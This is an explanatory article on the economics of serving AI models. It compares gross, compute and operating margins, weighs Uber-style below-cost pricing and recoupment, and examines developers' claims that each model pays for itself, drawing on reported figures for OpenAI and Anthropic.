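# Negative gross margins in AI inference: when they might normalise, and whether Uber is a precedent

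## What gross margin means for a company that serves AI models

Gross margin is the share of revenue a company keeps after paying the costs tied directly to its sales. Most software companies have high gross margins. Companies that sell the use of AI models have found this harder to achieve because every answer a model produces costs money to compute, and several have spent more on serving customers than those customers paid. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had a gross margin of minus 94% in 2024, according to the technology news outlet The Information. Cursor, a coding tool that has relied on models bought from developers, still had a gross margin of minus 23% in the quarter ending in January 2026.

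Both have since moved above zero, and the analyst Evans (2026) considers it clear that inference itself now earns a positive gross margin, though pricing and margin structure are far from settled. Commentators often compare the AI companies with Uber, which had 14 years of net losses before its first profitable year in 2023. But a net loss is different from a negative gross margin, and much of the disagreement about AI companies comes from confusing the two.

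### Why each request costs money

Inference means running a trained model to answer requests, while training is the earlier computation that produces the model. A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are units a few characters long, and it calculates each token of an answer in turn. Long documents and long answers therefore take more computing than short ones.

Many sellers also charge by the token, which is called usage-based pricing. *Anthropic*, a profile by the research firm Sacra, lists the Sonnet 5.5 model at $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million tokens written. At those rates, a request with 10,000 tokens of source material and a 1,000-token answer brings in three cents. Sellers discount cached input, which is text the model has already processed and can reuse. An AI agent that reads a body of code, edits files and runs tests may make many requests to finish one task.

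In ordinary software, by contrast, most of the expense is in writing the program, and each additional customer adds only a little for hosting and support. The vendor Monetizely puts the gross margin of Salesforce, a large business software company, at around 77% and attributes it to the near-zero cost of each extra user.

However, a company that serves AI models pays for computing capacity rather than for each request. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) note in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* that Anthropic typically contracts for capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and they compare it to an airline that has leased its aircraft and must now fill the seats. One more request costs very little if a chip is idle, but requires new capacity if every chip is busy. The "cost per token" is therefore an average, the bill for capacity divided by the tokens served, and it changes with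 utilisation, the share of paid-for capacity that is doing billable work. Anthropic publishes neither its token volumes nor its cost per token, so outsiders cannot calculate this average.

### Four kinds of seller

Model developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic pay both to train their own models and to serve them, in their own applications and to other companies' software.

Some companies host open-weight models, whose parameters the developer has published. The American company Fireworks, for instance, offers Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. A host does not need to train the model it sells, but any competitor with suitable chips can offer the same one.

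Resellers build a product on models they buy from a developer, whose price becomes their serving cost. The investor Tunguz describes reselling inference at cost as a zero-margin business, closer to a payment service than to a software company. A reseller has to add a mark-up, find a cheaper way to do the same work, or charge according to what the result is worth to the customer. (Mark-up and margin are easy to confuse here: a price 30% above cost gives a gross margin of 23%.)

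Cloud companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, rent computing capacity to the other sellers and also offer developers' models to their own business customers through marketplaces. More than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through these marketplaces. According to SemiAnalysis, Anthropic books the full revenue from tokens sold on Amazon's marketplace, while Amazon collects a fee for infrastructure and another fee or a share of revenue for distribution. Both companies can therefore earn a margin on the same sale.

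Many companies belong in more than one of these groups. Google develops models and runs a cloud. Cursor built its Composer 2.5 model on an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, which reduces its dependence on the developers it buys from. A company-wide margin may average a profitable line of business with an unprofitable one.

### One set of costs, several margins

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after subtracting cost of revenue, the costs that an income statement ties directly to the period's sales. OnlyCFO's *Answering the AI Gross Margin Debate* describes gross margin as the ceiling on profitability today, or what a company would keep if it stopped developing products and needed no sales staff. Compute margin subtracts only the computing cost of serving paying users. Operating margin subtracts all operating costs, including training, staff and marketing.

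A hypothetical developer has revenue of 100. It spends 45 on serving paying users, 30 on serving free users, 10 on payment processing and customer support, and 60 on training.

| Measure | Costs subtracted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compute margin | Serving paying users | 55% |
| Gross margin, with free users counted as marketing | Serving paying users; payment and support | 45% |
| Gross margin, with free users in cost of revenue | Serving all users; payment and support | 15% |
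| Margin after training | All of the above, plus training | −45% |

Every row describes the same business. The last figure would be its operating margin if it had no other costs; a real company's would be lower because of salaries and advertising. Moving the cost of serving free users between marketing and cost of revenue changes the gross margin by 30 percentage points but does not change the final loss. The Information reports that some AI startups already book part of their inference costs as marketing.

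Contribution margin measures only what one more sale adds after subtracting every cost that varies with it. If new customers of the invented developer behave like its present paying customers, each 100 of extra revenue brings 55 of extra cost and contributes 45. If the company wins them with a 20% discount, they pay 80 for service that still costs 55, and the contribution margin falls from 45% to 31%.

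There is a reasonable case for treating spending on free users as marketing. The venture capital firm a16z argues that short-term gross margin is a poor test of a free tier, and that investors should look at how many users later pay or bring the product into their companies, and whether they stay and spend more. But unlike an advertisement, which is a single expense, a free user who never pays keeps using computing capacity for as long as the service remains free. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) estimate in *Can AI companies become profitable?* that free users accounted for 40% to 50% of OpenAI's inference spending in 2025. They also had to infer how OpenAI had classified that spending, because its reported marketing costs for early 2025 looked too high to be marketing alone.

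Whether to count training as a cost of revenue is also disputed. OnlyCFO lists it among the typical costs of delivering an AI product. OpenAI's audited accounts separate research and development from cost of revenue. Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* gives the 2025 amounts as $19.18 billion for research and development and $7.5 billion for cost of revenue. The separation follows the usual treatment of software, where development is an investment that later sales repay. This treatment suits AI models less well if they go out of date quickly. GPT-5 was OpenAI's flagship for only about four months, and Sevilla and colleagues suggest thinking of such models as infrastructure that depreciates rapidly. If a developer must train a new model every few months to keep its customers, training is a recurring cost wherever it appears in the accounts.

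Anthropic's filing for a stock market listing shows how much gross margin depends on which costs are counted. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports a cost of revenue of $2.4 billion on revenue of about $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, which gives a gross margin of 85%. Subtracting Anthropic's total compute and infrastructure expense of $8.945 billion instead leaves 45% of revenue (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). Sacra cautions that the ratio of revenue to total compute does not establish a gross margin, since the total includes spending on more than serving customers' requests. Before the filing, PitchBook (2026) had used compute data to estimate Anthropic's second-quarter gross margin at about 44%.

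### Why growth does not cure a negative gross margin

A company with an operating loss can often grow out of it. If the invented developer counts the cost of serving free users in cost of revenue, it keeps 15 of every 100 in revenue and loses 45 after spending 60 on training. If revenue quadruples at the same gross margin and training still costs 60, gross profit reaches 60 and the loss disappears. Holding training costs flat is a generous assumption, because developers have tended to spend more on each generation of models, but revenue growth still adds to gross profit.

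A seller that spends 115 to earn 100 loses 15 before it has paid for any training. If it quadruples its revenue on the same terms, it loses 60. Critics of AI coding companies speak of "selling $1 for 50 cents", which would be a gross margin of minus 100%. Growth can still help such a company indirectly by lowering the cost of each request, for example if larger orders bring cheaper chips.

Price, unit cost, utilisation and customer mix can each change a gross margin. We can compare their effects on the same hypothetical developer, starting from a margin of 15%.

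A price rise of 10% lifts the margin to about 23%, provided no customer leaves or cuts back. Prices have also fallen. According to Sacra, Anthropic estimated that its price cuts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026.

Halving the computing cost of each request would bring the margin to about 53%. Unit cost depends on chips, software and how a company buys its capacity. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 to an operating loss of $567 million in the third. The company mainly blamed $5 billion of capacity bought on short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than comparable capacity under multi-year contracts, together with a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching donations (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

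Utilisation affects gross margin through unit cost, and can matter just as much. Suppose a seller pays 100 a month for chips that could do 200 worth of billable work at a fixed price. At 50% utilisation, its revenue just covers the cost of the chips. At 80%, it takes in 160 and has a margin of 37.5%. At 40%, it takes in 80 and has a margin of minus 25%.

Customer mix means who pays and on what terms. The developer spends 30 on serving free users. If the users who account for 10 of that began to pay at the same rates as existing customers, its margin would rise from 15% to about 29%. A flat-rate plan charges a fixed monthly price for a usage allowance, so it brings in the same revenue from a subscriber who exhausts the allowance as from one who hardly opens the application. A shift towards heavy users can therefore lower the plan's margin while its sales are rising.

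### What it would mean to normalise

A seller's gross margin has normalised when it is positive, stable and does not depend on investors subsidising its prices. One good quarter is not enough to show stability. The margin must not depend on subsidised prices from suppliers either. A reseller may have a healthy margin only because the developer supplying its models sells below cost, and it would lose that margin if the developer raised its prices.

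How far the gross margin rises above zero also matters. At zero, growth stops adding to the loss, but nothing is left to pay for training or staff. PitchBook calculated that Anthropic's $965 billion valuation in 2026 required gross margins of 40% to 50%, along with very large revenue growth. Software companies usually have gross margins of 70% to 80%, and Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* cites reported internal projections that Anthropic would reach 77% by 2028.

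These thresholds are far apart in practice. To reach a 70% gross margin at its present prices, the invented developer would have to cut its computing cost by 73% if the cost of serving free users counts as cost of revenue, and by 56% if it counts as marketing. To go from 15% to 70% by raising prices alone, it would have to charge nearly three times as much and lose no business. A forecast that margins will normalise by a given year means little unless the forecaster specifies the threshold and how free users are counted.

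### Three views of how margins recover

One view is that sellers should accept losses now to win customers, then raise prices once those customers depend on the product. A second is that the cost of serving models will fall far enough to restore margins without a price rise. A third is that competition will force sellers to pass most savings on to customers, which will keep margins thin.

A plan to raise prices later depends on whether rivals are still there by then and whether customers would stay if a rival were cheaper. A company that instead waits for costs to fall needs the cost of a finished task to drop, since cheaper tokens help little if an agent on a fixed-price plan uses many more of them. Whether lower costs improve margins or competition keeps them thin depends on how long a seller can keep a saving or a better model to itself, which is still uncertain. Sevilla and colleagues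 write that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably surpassed GPT-5 within three months. They add that competition among a few large companies often leaves profits high, because customers have few alternatives.

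## The case for taking losses now and profits later

Selling below cost to win customers is a form of investment. Several commentators think AI companies are investing this way, following the example of Amazon and Uber.

### Growth before profit

The best-known argument for growing at a loss comes from Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and a partner at the venture capital firm Greylock, who calls the strategy blitzscaling. In *The Blitzscaling Basics*, Hoffman and Yeh (2019) define it as putting speed ahead of efficiency before knowing whether the sacrifice will be worthwhile. Hoffman told Fortune (2018) that this includes spending capital inefficiently.

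The argument depends on what Hoffman and Yeh call first-scaler advantage. Skilled staff and investors prefer a market leader, which helps it build better products and grow further. Hoffman explains in Greylock's *Blitzscaling From Startup to Scaleup* that reaching a large size first matters more than entering the market first. Being efficient early is no use to a company that loses such a market, and the winner can fix its inefficiency later. Hoffman and Yeh limit the claim to cases where the prize is big and the competition intense. They also warn that Oracle, the database company, nearly went bankrupt after concentrating on sales growth in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

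Blitzscaling is broader than selling below cost. Amazon, Hoffman and Yeh's main example, had more than $16 billion in operating cash flow in 2016 and invested $10 billion. Uber used investors' money to lower fares and raise drivers' pay. An AI developer with a good gross margin and an enormous training bill looks more like Amazon, while a coding tool that pays more for tokens than it charges its users looks more like Uber in its subsidised years.

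### The pattern applied to AI

In March 2026, Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* described low AI prices as a way to hook users, a strategy Amazon and Uber had used. May Habib, chief executive of the business AI company Writer, predicted in the article that the model developers would go public and that "they're going to raise prices because they have to". Public shareholders will want growing earnings. Axios counts cheap consumer subscriptions among the most heavily subsidised products.

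Some evidence supports the claim that subscriptions are cheap. SemiAnalysis ran coding tasks on $200-a-month plans until it reached their limits. According to DSHR's Blog (2026), a month's allowance was worth $8,000 of tokens at list price from Anthropic and $14,000 from OpenAI. List prices may be far above serving cost, but a subscriber who used the whole Anthropic allowance would still cost more than $200 to serve unless serving cost was below 2.5% of list price. However, the test measured maximum use, and typical use may be much lower.

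There are also signs of repricing. *The Unsustainable Subsidy* (Tunguz, 2026) looks at three years of prices and finds that flagship models became cheaper and then more expensive. Tunguz describes OpenAI's flagship as "seemingly subsidized for a while". But a newer flagship is usually better, so a higher price does not prove that the old one was sold below cost.

A weak point in Habib's prediction is that a company under pressure to show profits may want to charge more, but what it can charge depends on what else its customers could buy. In June 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic were both expected to go public, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Weighs Significant Price Cuts in Rivalry With Anthropic* (2026) reported that OpenAI was considering lower prices because it expected Anthropic to make similar cuts.

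In *The Uber Trap for AI*, the blogger jerryz describes and rejects a fuller version of the case that does not rely on shareholder pressure. In this version, better chips and algorithms will make each token much cheaper to produce. More users will generate more data, which will improve the model and attract still more users, until the leader can set its price. The market will also expand from chat to agents and robotics, making today's losses small compared with later sales. Uber's supporters made parallel claims about driverless cars, its network of riders and drivers, and its expansion into logistics.

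In *AI Has an Uber Problem*, the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly (2024) largely agrees that this is the strategy but condemns it. In his view, the richest investors choose the winners before customers can. Uber and Lyft used subsidies to drive out competitors, then raised prices sharply to become profitable. He thinks heavily funded AI companies may also have to crush their competitors to meet investors' expectations.

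O'Reilly objects to some heavy spending, but he approves of Tesla and SpaceX using capital for research and factories, and he accepts that training large models is expensive. He contrasts Amazon with Uber because Amazon took in little investment capital and financed itself with debt supported by its cash flow. If he is right, the "Amazon and Uber playbook" combines two different strategies, and Amazon's success is weak evidence for selling below cost.

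### From a low price to a later profit

The seller first prices below cost to attract customers. Rivals must match the price and lose money too, or keep their prices and lose sales. Some close, merge or stop expanding, and investors become reluctant to back new ones. Meanwhile, customers build the product into their work, which makes it harder to switch. The seller can then raise its price, or hold it steady while falling costs widen the margin. Earning back the early losses through later profits above the competitive level is called recoupment.

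Two strategies involve taking losses now for profits later. Predatory pricing is meant to remove or discipline rivals so that the seller can later charge more than a competitive market would allow. Penetration pricing uses a low introductory price to win customers, and it can be profitable even if every rival survives, as long as the seller later earns enough ordinary profit from those customers to cover its early losses.

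Suppose a seller loses $100 up front on each new customer, then receives a fixed contribution at the end of each year from every customer who has stayed. At a 10% discount rate, a contribution of about $22 a year repays the loss if 90% of customers stay from one year to the next, but the seller needs about $83 if only 60% stay. The more easily customers switch, therefore, the smaller the introductory discount a seller can afford.

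### How large the later profits must be

Later profits are worth less than the same sum today, because the money could have earned a return elsewhere. They are also uncertain. The plan breaks even when:

chance of winning × present value of extra profits = present value of losses

"Extra" means profit beyond what the company would have earned without taking the losses. The present value of each year's amount is that amount divided by (1 + r)^t, where r is the discount rate and t is the number of years until the money arrives.

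If a company loses $5 billion a year for four years, the present value of its losses at a 10% discount rate is about $15.8 billion. To recover that over the following ten years, it needs about $3.8 billion a year in extra profit, because one dollar a year over that period is worth about $4.20 today. Without discounting, $2 billion a year would be enough.

That assumes success is certain. If the chance of winning is one in three, extra profit in the winning case must be three times as large. Other changes to the example also matter:

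| Case | Extra profit needed per year |
|---|---|
| Ten years of extra profit, certain to arrive | $3.8 billion |
| Two break-even years before the extra profit starts | $4.6 billion |
| Discount rate of 20% | $6.4 billion |
| Extra profit lasts only three years | $9.3 billion |
| One-in-three chance of winning | $11.3 billion |
| One-in-three chance, and only three years of extra profit | $28.0 billion |

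A short delay in profits does little harm. The chance of winning and how long the advantage lasts matter far more, and both are hard to estimate for companies whose models can lose their lead within months.

### Why economists doubted that predatory pricing pays

In 1958 the economist John McGee argued that predatory pricing would have been foolish even for Standard Oil, the company most famous for it. *Venture Predation* (Wansley and Weinstein, 2023) summarises his reasons. The predator loses more than its victims because it sells more, and its losses grow as it gains share. Buying the rivals would bring monopoly profits sooner. Rivals can suspend production during the price war and return when prices rise. If they don't return, new companies may enter.

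A 1971 study by Roland Koller seemed to confirm that predation was rare. He examined 26 American cases that plaintiffs had won and that left an adequate factual record. He counted only seven real attempts at predation. Four of those succeeded, three of them through a merger or collusion. Koller acknowledged that predation might be rare because it was illegal.

McGee's point that losses grow with sales applies to AI more than to most software, because every use adds to the cost. Chan, Fukushima and Sengupta point out in *Antitrust Similarities and Differences Between Browser Competition and AI Competition* (2026) that this favours companies able to cover the cost from their other businesses. The added cost of each use also makes a price war more expensive for whichever company attracts the most usage.

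American courts adopted much of this scepticism. In *Brooke Group Ltd. v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp.* (1993), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a price war over generic cigarettes. Liggett had introduced them at about 30% below the price of branded ones, and Brown & Williamson undercut Liggett. The Court accepted that a jury could find Brown & Williamson had priced below cost for 18 months, but still ruled in the company's favour.

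To win, a plaintiff must show that the price was below an appropriate measure of cost and that the seller had a reasonable prospect (a "dangerous probability" under the main monopoly statute) of recouping its losses. The later gains must cover both the losses and "the time value of the money", as in the worked example. The Court found no sign that Brown & Williamson was likely to gain the power to raise generic prices above the competitive level.

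Losses are harder to recoup in a shared market. Brown & Williamson had 11% to 12% of cigarette sales, so the industry would have had to earn about $9 of extra profit for Brown & Williamson to recover each $1 it spent on the price war. The other $8 would have gone to competitors that had taken no risk. If the company in the worked example ended up with 40% of its market, the industry would have to earn about $9.4 billion of extra profit for the company to get the $3.8 billion it needs.

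According to the Court, a plaintiff's case may also fail if new companies can enter easily, or if the seller lacks the capacity to serve its rivals' customers and cannot quickly add more. Capacity is a constraint in AI, as Anthropic's costly short-term purchases in 2026 showed. A developer that drove out a large rival might not be able to serve the rival's customers at a profit for some time.

Whether a price is below cost also depends on how cost is measured. The parties in *Brooke Group* agreed to use average variable cost, meaning the costs that change with output, divided by the number of units sold, and the Court did not choose a measure for other cases. This measure excludes the cost of training a model, which is the same however many requests the model later answers, so a developer could lose billions of dollars a year and still be selling above cost. An operating loss is therefore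 poor evidence of predatory pricing, although investors still need later profits to recoup it.

### Investors can profit before the company does

Starting in the 1980s, economists showed that predatory pricing can be rational when companies have limited information. A rival may wrongly conclude that a low price reflects a technical advance and give up, or its lenders may make the same mistake and stop financing it. AI developers disclose little about their serving costs, so a competitor or its lenders could easily misread a price cut.

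Wansley and Weinstein add that venture investors can profit from below-cost pricing even if the company never recoups its losses. Investors fund a startup to price below cost until it drives out rivals and gains a dominant share. Its early investors, and often its founders, then sell their shares to people who believe the company can recoup those losses. Benchmark, which led Uber's first large funding round, made about $5.8 billion from an initial investment of $9 million. When the article appeared, Uber had only just reported its first operating profit.

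Suppose the company in the earlier example instead has a one-in-three chance of earning $6 billion a year in extra profit for ten years, and no other source of value. At the end of the four loss-making years, that prospect is worth about $12.3 billion. The losses, with interest, come to $23.2 billion, so the plan as a whole was a bad investment. But someone who put in $500 million at the start and still owns 20% can sell that stake for nearly $2.5 billion. The buyer may also be acting rationally, because the share price has to reflect only future profits, and the past losses fall on whoever financed them.

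Wansley and Weinstein also examine WeWork, which rented out shared offices. It opened sites close to competitors and undercut them. One competitor cut its monthly rate from $550 a desk to $350. Another failed to raise money because investors asked how it could compete with WeWork. WeWork filed to go public in 2019, disclosing a loss of $1.69 billion for the previous year, and then abandoned the listing. SoftBank, which had invested or lent more than $20 billion, lost most of it.

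The scooter company Bird failed for a different reason. It flooded pavements with cheap scooters, but its competitor Lime also had venture funding and initially charged even less. Wansley and Weinstein write that "the Achilles' heel of a venture predator is another venture predator". This is a serious problem for anyone who expects one AI developer to outlast the others' funding. OpenAI and Anthropic together received 74% of venture funding in February 2026, according to Axios, while Google can draw on the profits of its other businesses.

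*Venture Predation* does not apply its theory to AI, which it mentions only as one of the technologies that would have been a better use of investors' money. The parallel is obvious, since early backers of an AI company can also sell before it has earned back its losses. However, Wansley and Weinstein reserve the word "predatory" for below-cost pricing that a company aims at particular competitors and sustains over time. They accept that startups may charge little or nothing while testing a product or building a network. A free chatbot or a generous subscription would not meet their definition without evidence that the company was targeting particular competitors and keeping its prices below cost over time.

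Some of AI's largest backers also earn cloud revenue from the developers they fund, even if those developers never recoup their losses. ProMarket cites a Federal Trade Commission report which found that Microsoft's investment in OpenAI and Amazon's in Anthropic were in some sense tied to commitments to spend on the investors' own cloud services. Their continued funding is therefore weak evidence that they expect high margins at the developers.

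### Price cuts that come from lower costs

A price cut may also pass on a real saving. Suppose the cost of a task falls from 60 to 30 and the seller lowers its price from 100 to 60. Customers pay 40% less, but the gross margin rises from 40% to 50%. If the seller lowers the price to 25, it loses 5 on every task and needs outside money to continue. The *Brooke Group* opinion treats an above-cost price that reflects a seller's greater efficiency as ordinary competition, even if rivals cannot match that price.

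The Chinese commentator 研外之意, in *OpenAI 的大模型价格战，历史早已写过结局* ("OpenAI's model price war: history has already written the ending"), distinguishes price cuts funded by efficiency gains (a flywheel) from price cuts that need a continuous supply of investors' money (a pump). The commentator puts Amazon's cloud business in the first group, because it stayed profitable while cutting prices more than 100 times between 2006 and 2018. On this account OpenAI may belong in the second, because it had an operating loss of $9.3 billion on revenue of $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

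OpenAI's operating loss is almost twice the annual loss in the worked example, so it needs very large later profits. But that loss includes costs other than serving, and OpenAI reportedly found a way to halve its inference costs, so the comparison doesn't show whether a particular price cut is a subsidy. We would need the product's serving cost and its price after discounts to tell.

Even a seller with lower costs may fail to drive out its rivals. Intel began a long series of price cuts after its competitor AMD gained market share in 1998, when Intel had 13 chip factories to AMD's two. AMD eventually sold its factories but survived, and recovered with a new line of processors in 2017. Rivals can also end a price war by merging, as the Chinese ride-hailing companies Didi and Kuaidi did in 2015. 研外之意 calls a merger between OpenAI and Anthropic very unlikely, partly because it would cause severe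 antitrust problems.

### Conditions for recoupment

For the full strategy to work in AI, most of the following conditions must hold. Penetration pricing can succeed without the third if customers are loyal enough.

1. The seller is giving up money to win customers. For a claim of below-cost pricing, the comparison is between the price and the serving cost of the same product, with paid usage, free tiers and flat-rate plans considered separately.
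2. The low price wins business that the seller would not otherwise have had. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) argues that buyers care more about the value they get from a token than about its price.
3. Rivals leave or stop expanding, and new ones do not replace them when prices rise.
4. The seller can obtain enough computing capacity to serve the customers it gains, at a cost that leaves a profit.
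5. Customers stay after a price rise. Chan and colleagues observe that people already use several AI products at once, which makes a single winner less likely.
6. If the plan relies on falling costs instead of higher prices, the seller keeps a good part of the saving.
7. The extra profit is large enough, and lasts long enough, to repay the losses with interest, and funding does not run out before it arrives.

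## The case that falling costs restore margins without price rises

A seller can turn a negative gross margin positive without raising its price if its costs fall quickly enough. For example, a task that costs 60 to serve and sells for 50 has a gross margin of minus 20%. If the serving cost then falls by 60% a year and the price by 30%, the margin reaches 31% after one year and 61% after two. If the price falls at the same rate as the cost, the margin stays at minus 20%.

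Better chips and more efficient models have already produced large savings. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that OpenAI had a negative gross margin on GPT-4 when it ran the model on Nvidia's Hopper chips. Computing capacity costs about $10 million to $15 million per megawatt, and Anthropic's revenue has since reached as much as $50 million per megawatt. At $50 million, the margin after computing costs would be 70% to 80%. Lower costs may not explain all of the change, because revenue per megawatt also rises when customers pay more for a better model.

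The chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic argue that serving models is already profitable and that the losses come from training the next one. OpenAI's Sam Altman said in August 2025, in Axios' *Sam Altman* (2025), "If we didn't pay for training, we'd be a very profitable company." But OpenAI lost $21 billion that year, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). Removing its entire $19.18 billion research and development bill would still leave a loss of nearly $2 billion.

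In December 2025, Altman said that inference would take up a growing share of OpenAI's computing capacity until it "subsumes the training expense", according to Search Engine Journal. He added that OpenAI would be profitable much earlier if it were not increasing its training costs so fast.

### Each model as a separate business

Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave the best-known version of the argument to Stripe co-founder John Collison in Cheeky Pint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei on designing AGI-pilled products*. Dubach quotes the figures in *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls*. A developer spends $100 million training a model in 2023 and earns $200 million from it in 2024. In 2024 it also spends $1 billion training a successor, which earns $2 billion in 2025, and so on.

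| Year | Revenue from last year's model ($m) | Training the next model ($m) | Company's result ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0 | 100 | −100 |
| 2024 | 200 | 1,000 | −800 |
| 2025 | 2,000 | 10,000 | −8,000 |

The company earns twice what it spent to train each model, but it still reports a growing loss because it is also training the next model, which costs ten times as much.

If each model earns R times its training cost and its successor costs g times as much to train, the company's profit or loss in a given year is (R − g) times the training cost of the model on sale. With R at 2 and g at 10, the company loses eight times that cost, or four times its revenue. Growth alone does not improve that ratio; g has to fall. The company breaks even if training costs only double from one model to the next.

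OpenAI's training costs are growing more slowly than in this example. It planned to spend $32 billion on training in 2026 and $65 billion in 2027, according to a report by The Information quoted in MBI Deep Dives' *The Long-term Reality of Hyperscalers*. The company's losses are also shrinking relative to its revenue. Revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). That was up around 50% from the previous quarter, while the operating loss rose from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*). OpenAI therefore lost about $1.09 for each dollar of revenue, down from about $1.50.

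Some reported losses have little to do with training. Anthropic had a net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, but $72.4 billion of it came from non-cash charges (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*). The recorded value of the company's notes, which are debt that converts into shares, had risen with its valuation. Anthropic's cash flow for the period was positive, at $3.9 billion (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*).

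Amodei described two ways the pattern could end. Models may become too expensive to enlarge further, so training costs level off. In the example, the $10 billion model would bring in $20 billion in 2026, and if its successor also cost $10 billion, the company would make a $10 billion profit. Alternatively, models may stop improving. If the $10 billion model sold no better than its predecessor, it would bring in $2 billion and the company would lose $8 billion on it. Amodei thinks this would be a one-time loss, after which the business would return to its earlier size.

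### The margin that the argument needs

The example leaves out serving costs, which can change the result a good deal. Dubach reports that Amodei acknowledged these costs but suggested they would not change the basic picture. A model whose revenue is twice its training cost repays that cost only if its gross margin is at least 50%. At the 33% margin OpenAI reported to investors for 2025, $200 million of revenue leaves $66 million to cover $100 million of training costs.

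Amodei included serving costs when he spoke to Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026. In this version, a model costs $1 billion to train and $1 billion to serve, and brings in $4 billion, which gives a gross margin of 75%. The model makes $2 billion after both costs, but the company loses money because it is spending $10 billion on the next one.

Amodei also described a more settled industry, in which a developer pays $100 billion a year for computing and uses half of it for training. The other half supports $150 billion of revenue, so the gross margin is 67% and the profit is $50 billion. He stressed that the numbers were stylised and did not describe Anthropic. They also leave out salaries and all other costs apart from computing.

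More generally, if training takes a share t of computing costs and the gross margin is m, revenue is (1 − t)/(1 − m) times total computing costs, so it covers them only if m is greater than t. OpenAI's revenue did not cover its computing costs in 2025. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that it spent $8.3 billion on computing for research and $8.8 billion on serving, so research took 49% of the total when the gross margin was only 33%. Anthropic's revenue was well above its total compute and infrastructure expense in the first half of 2026.

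Patel asked why a developer that expected rapid progress would put only half of its spending into training. Amodei answered that returns to training diminish. Raising the share to 70% would pay for a model only 1.4 times as large, and the extra $20 billion might do more good spent on serving customers or hiring engineers.

Amodei thinks profits in this industry depend largely on forecasting demand, because developers reserve capacity so far ahead. If customers needed only $30 billion of the $100 billion of capacity in his example, revenue would be $90 billion and the company would lose $10 billion, but it would have plenty of capacity left for research. If they needed $70 billion, it would make a profit of $110 billion and have little capacity left for research.

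In practice, both companies' results have suffered when demand was higher than they had planned for. OpenAI expected its gross margin to rise from 40% in 2024 to 46% in 2025, but it fell to 33%. According to MBI Deep Dives, the company attributed this to having to buy more expensive computing at the last minute. Costly short-term capacity similarly contributed to Anthropic's operating loss in the third quarter of 2026. Amodei's example leaves out this expense because he assumes that a company meets extra demand by taking capacity from research at no extra cost.

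The fall in OpenAI's margin also shows that cheaper tokens alone are not enough. Its serving costs quadrupled in 2025, while its revenue grew about 3.5-fold. Yet Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's compute margin, which counts only paying users, improved that year. On the figures Sevilla and colleagues use, serving paying users cost about $4.5 billion, which implies a compute margin of roughly 66%. Most of the difference between that and OpenAI's 33% margin is the cost of serving free users.

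### What GPT-5 earned and what it cost

Sevilla and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI tested the claim that each model pays for itself. Since OpenAI's financial figures cover the whole company, they counted everything it sold while GPT-5 was its flagship model, from 7 August to 11 December 2025.

| Item | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Revenue | $6 billion |
| Computing cost of serving paying and free users | $4 billion |
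| Gross profit | $2 billion (about 30% of revenue) |
| Research and development in the four months before launch | $5 billion |
| Gross profit minus research and development | −$3 billion |

They used reports of OpenAI's monthly sales at the start and end of the period to estimate revenue. For serving costs, they began with the reported 33% margin for 2025 and assigned GPT-5's months a share of the year's costs in proportion to revenue. The 30% estimate is therefore not an independent check on what OpenAI told investors. Their 90% confidence interval runs from 25% to 45%.

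Running the products also required about $1 billion for staff, $0.5 billion for sales and marketing, and $0.2 billion for legal and office costs. After these costs, but before research and development, OpenAI roughly broke even, with an estimated margin between -30% and 10% of revenue. Sevilla and colleagues left out the roughly 20% of revenue that OpenAI reportedly passed to Microsoft, because they see it as profit-sharing between the two companies.

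At this rate of gross profit, GPT-5 would have needed about ten months to repay the $5 billion, but it had only four. Even at the 75% margin in Amodei's example, $6 billion of revenue would have left $4.5 billion in gross profit, $0.5 billion too little.

The $5 billion figure is the most debatable. Sevilla and colleagues started counting in April 2025, when OpenAI released its o3 model, and allocated about 35% of an estimated $15 billion annual budget to the months before GPT-5. The figure would be higher if it included work on earlier reasoning models that contributed to GPT-5, and lower if it excluded spending that will benefit later models. Staff costs are also uncertain because the researchers had to assume that 40% of pay went to running products and the rest to research.

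Epoch AI also analysed a longer period that included GPT-5.2. By early March 2026, the combined gross profit was around $4 billion, against development costs of more than $7 billion. Another three months of sales might have closed the gap. Epoch AI has commercial relationships with OpenAI and Anthropic, but neither company reviewed the analysis.

Part of the disagreement with Amodei may come from counting different costs. His examples use the cost of training a model, while Epoch AI's figure covers all research and development, including failed experiments. A company has to pay for those experiments whether or not it assigns them to a particular model.

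### Whether training belongs in the margin

GPT-5's four months may have been unusually short, but Anthropic's models do not last long either. *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) reports that more than 80% of the company's current revenue comes from models no more than six months old. A $1 billion training bill comes to $42 million a month if the model sells for two years, but $167 million a month if it sells for six months.

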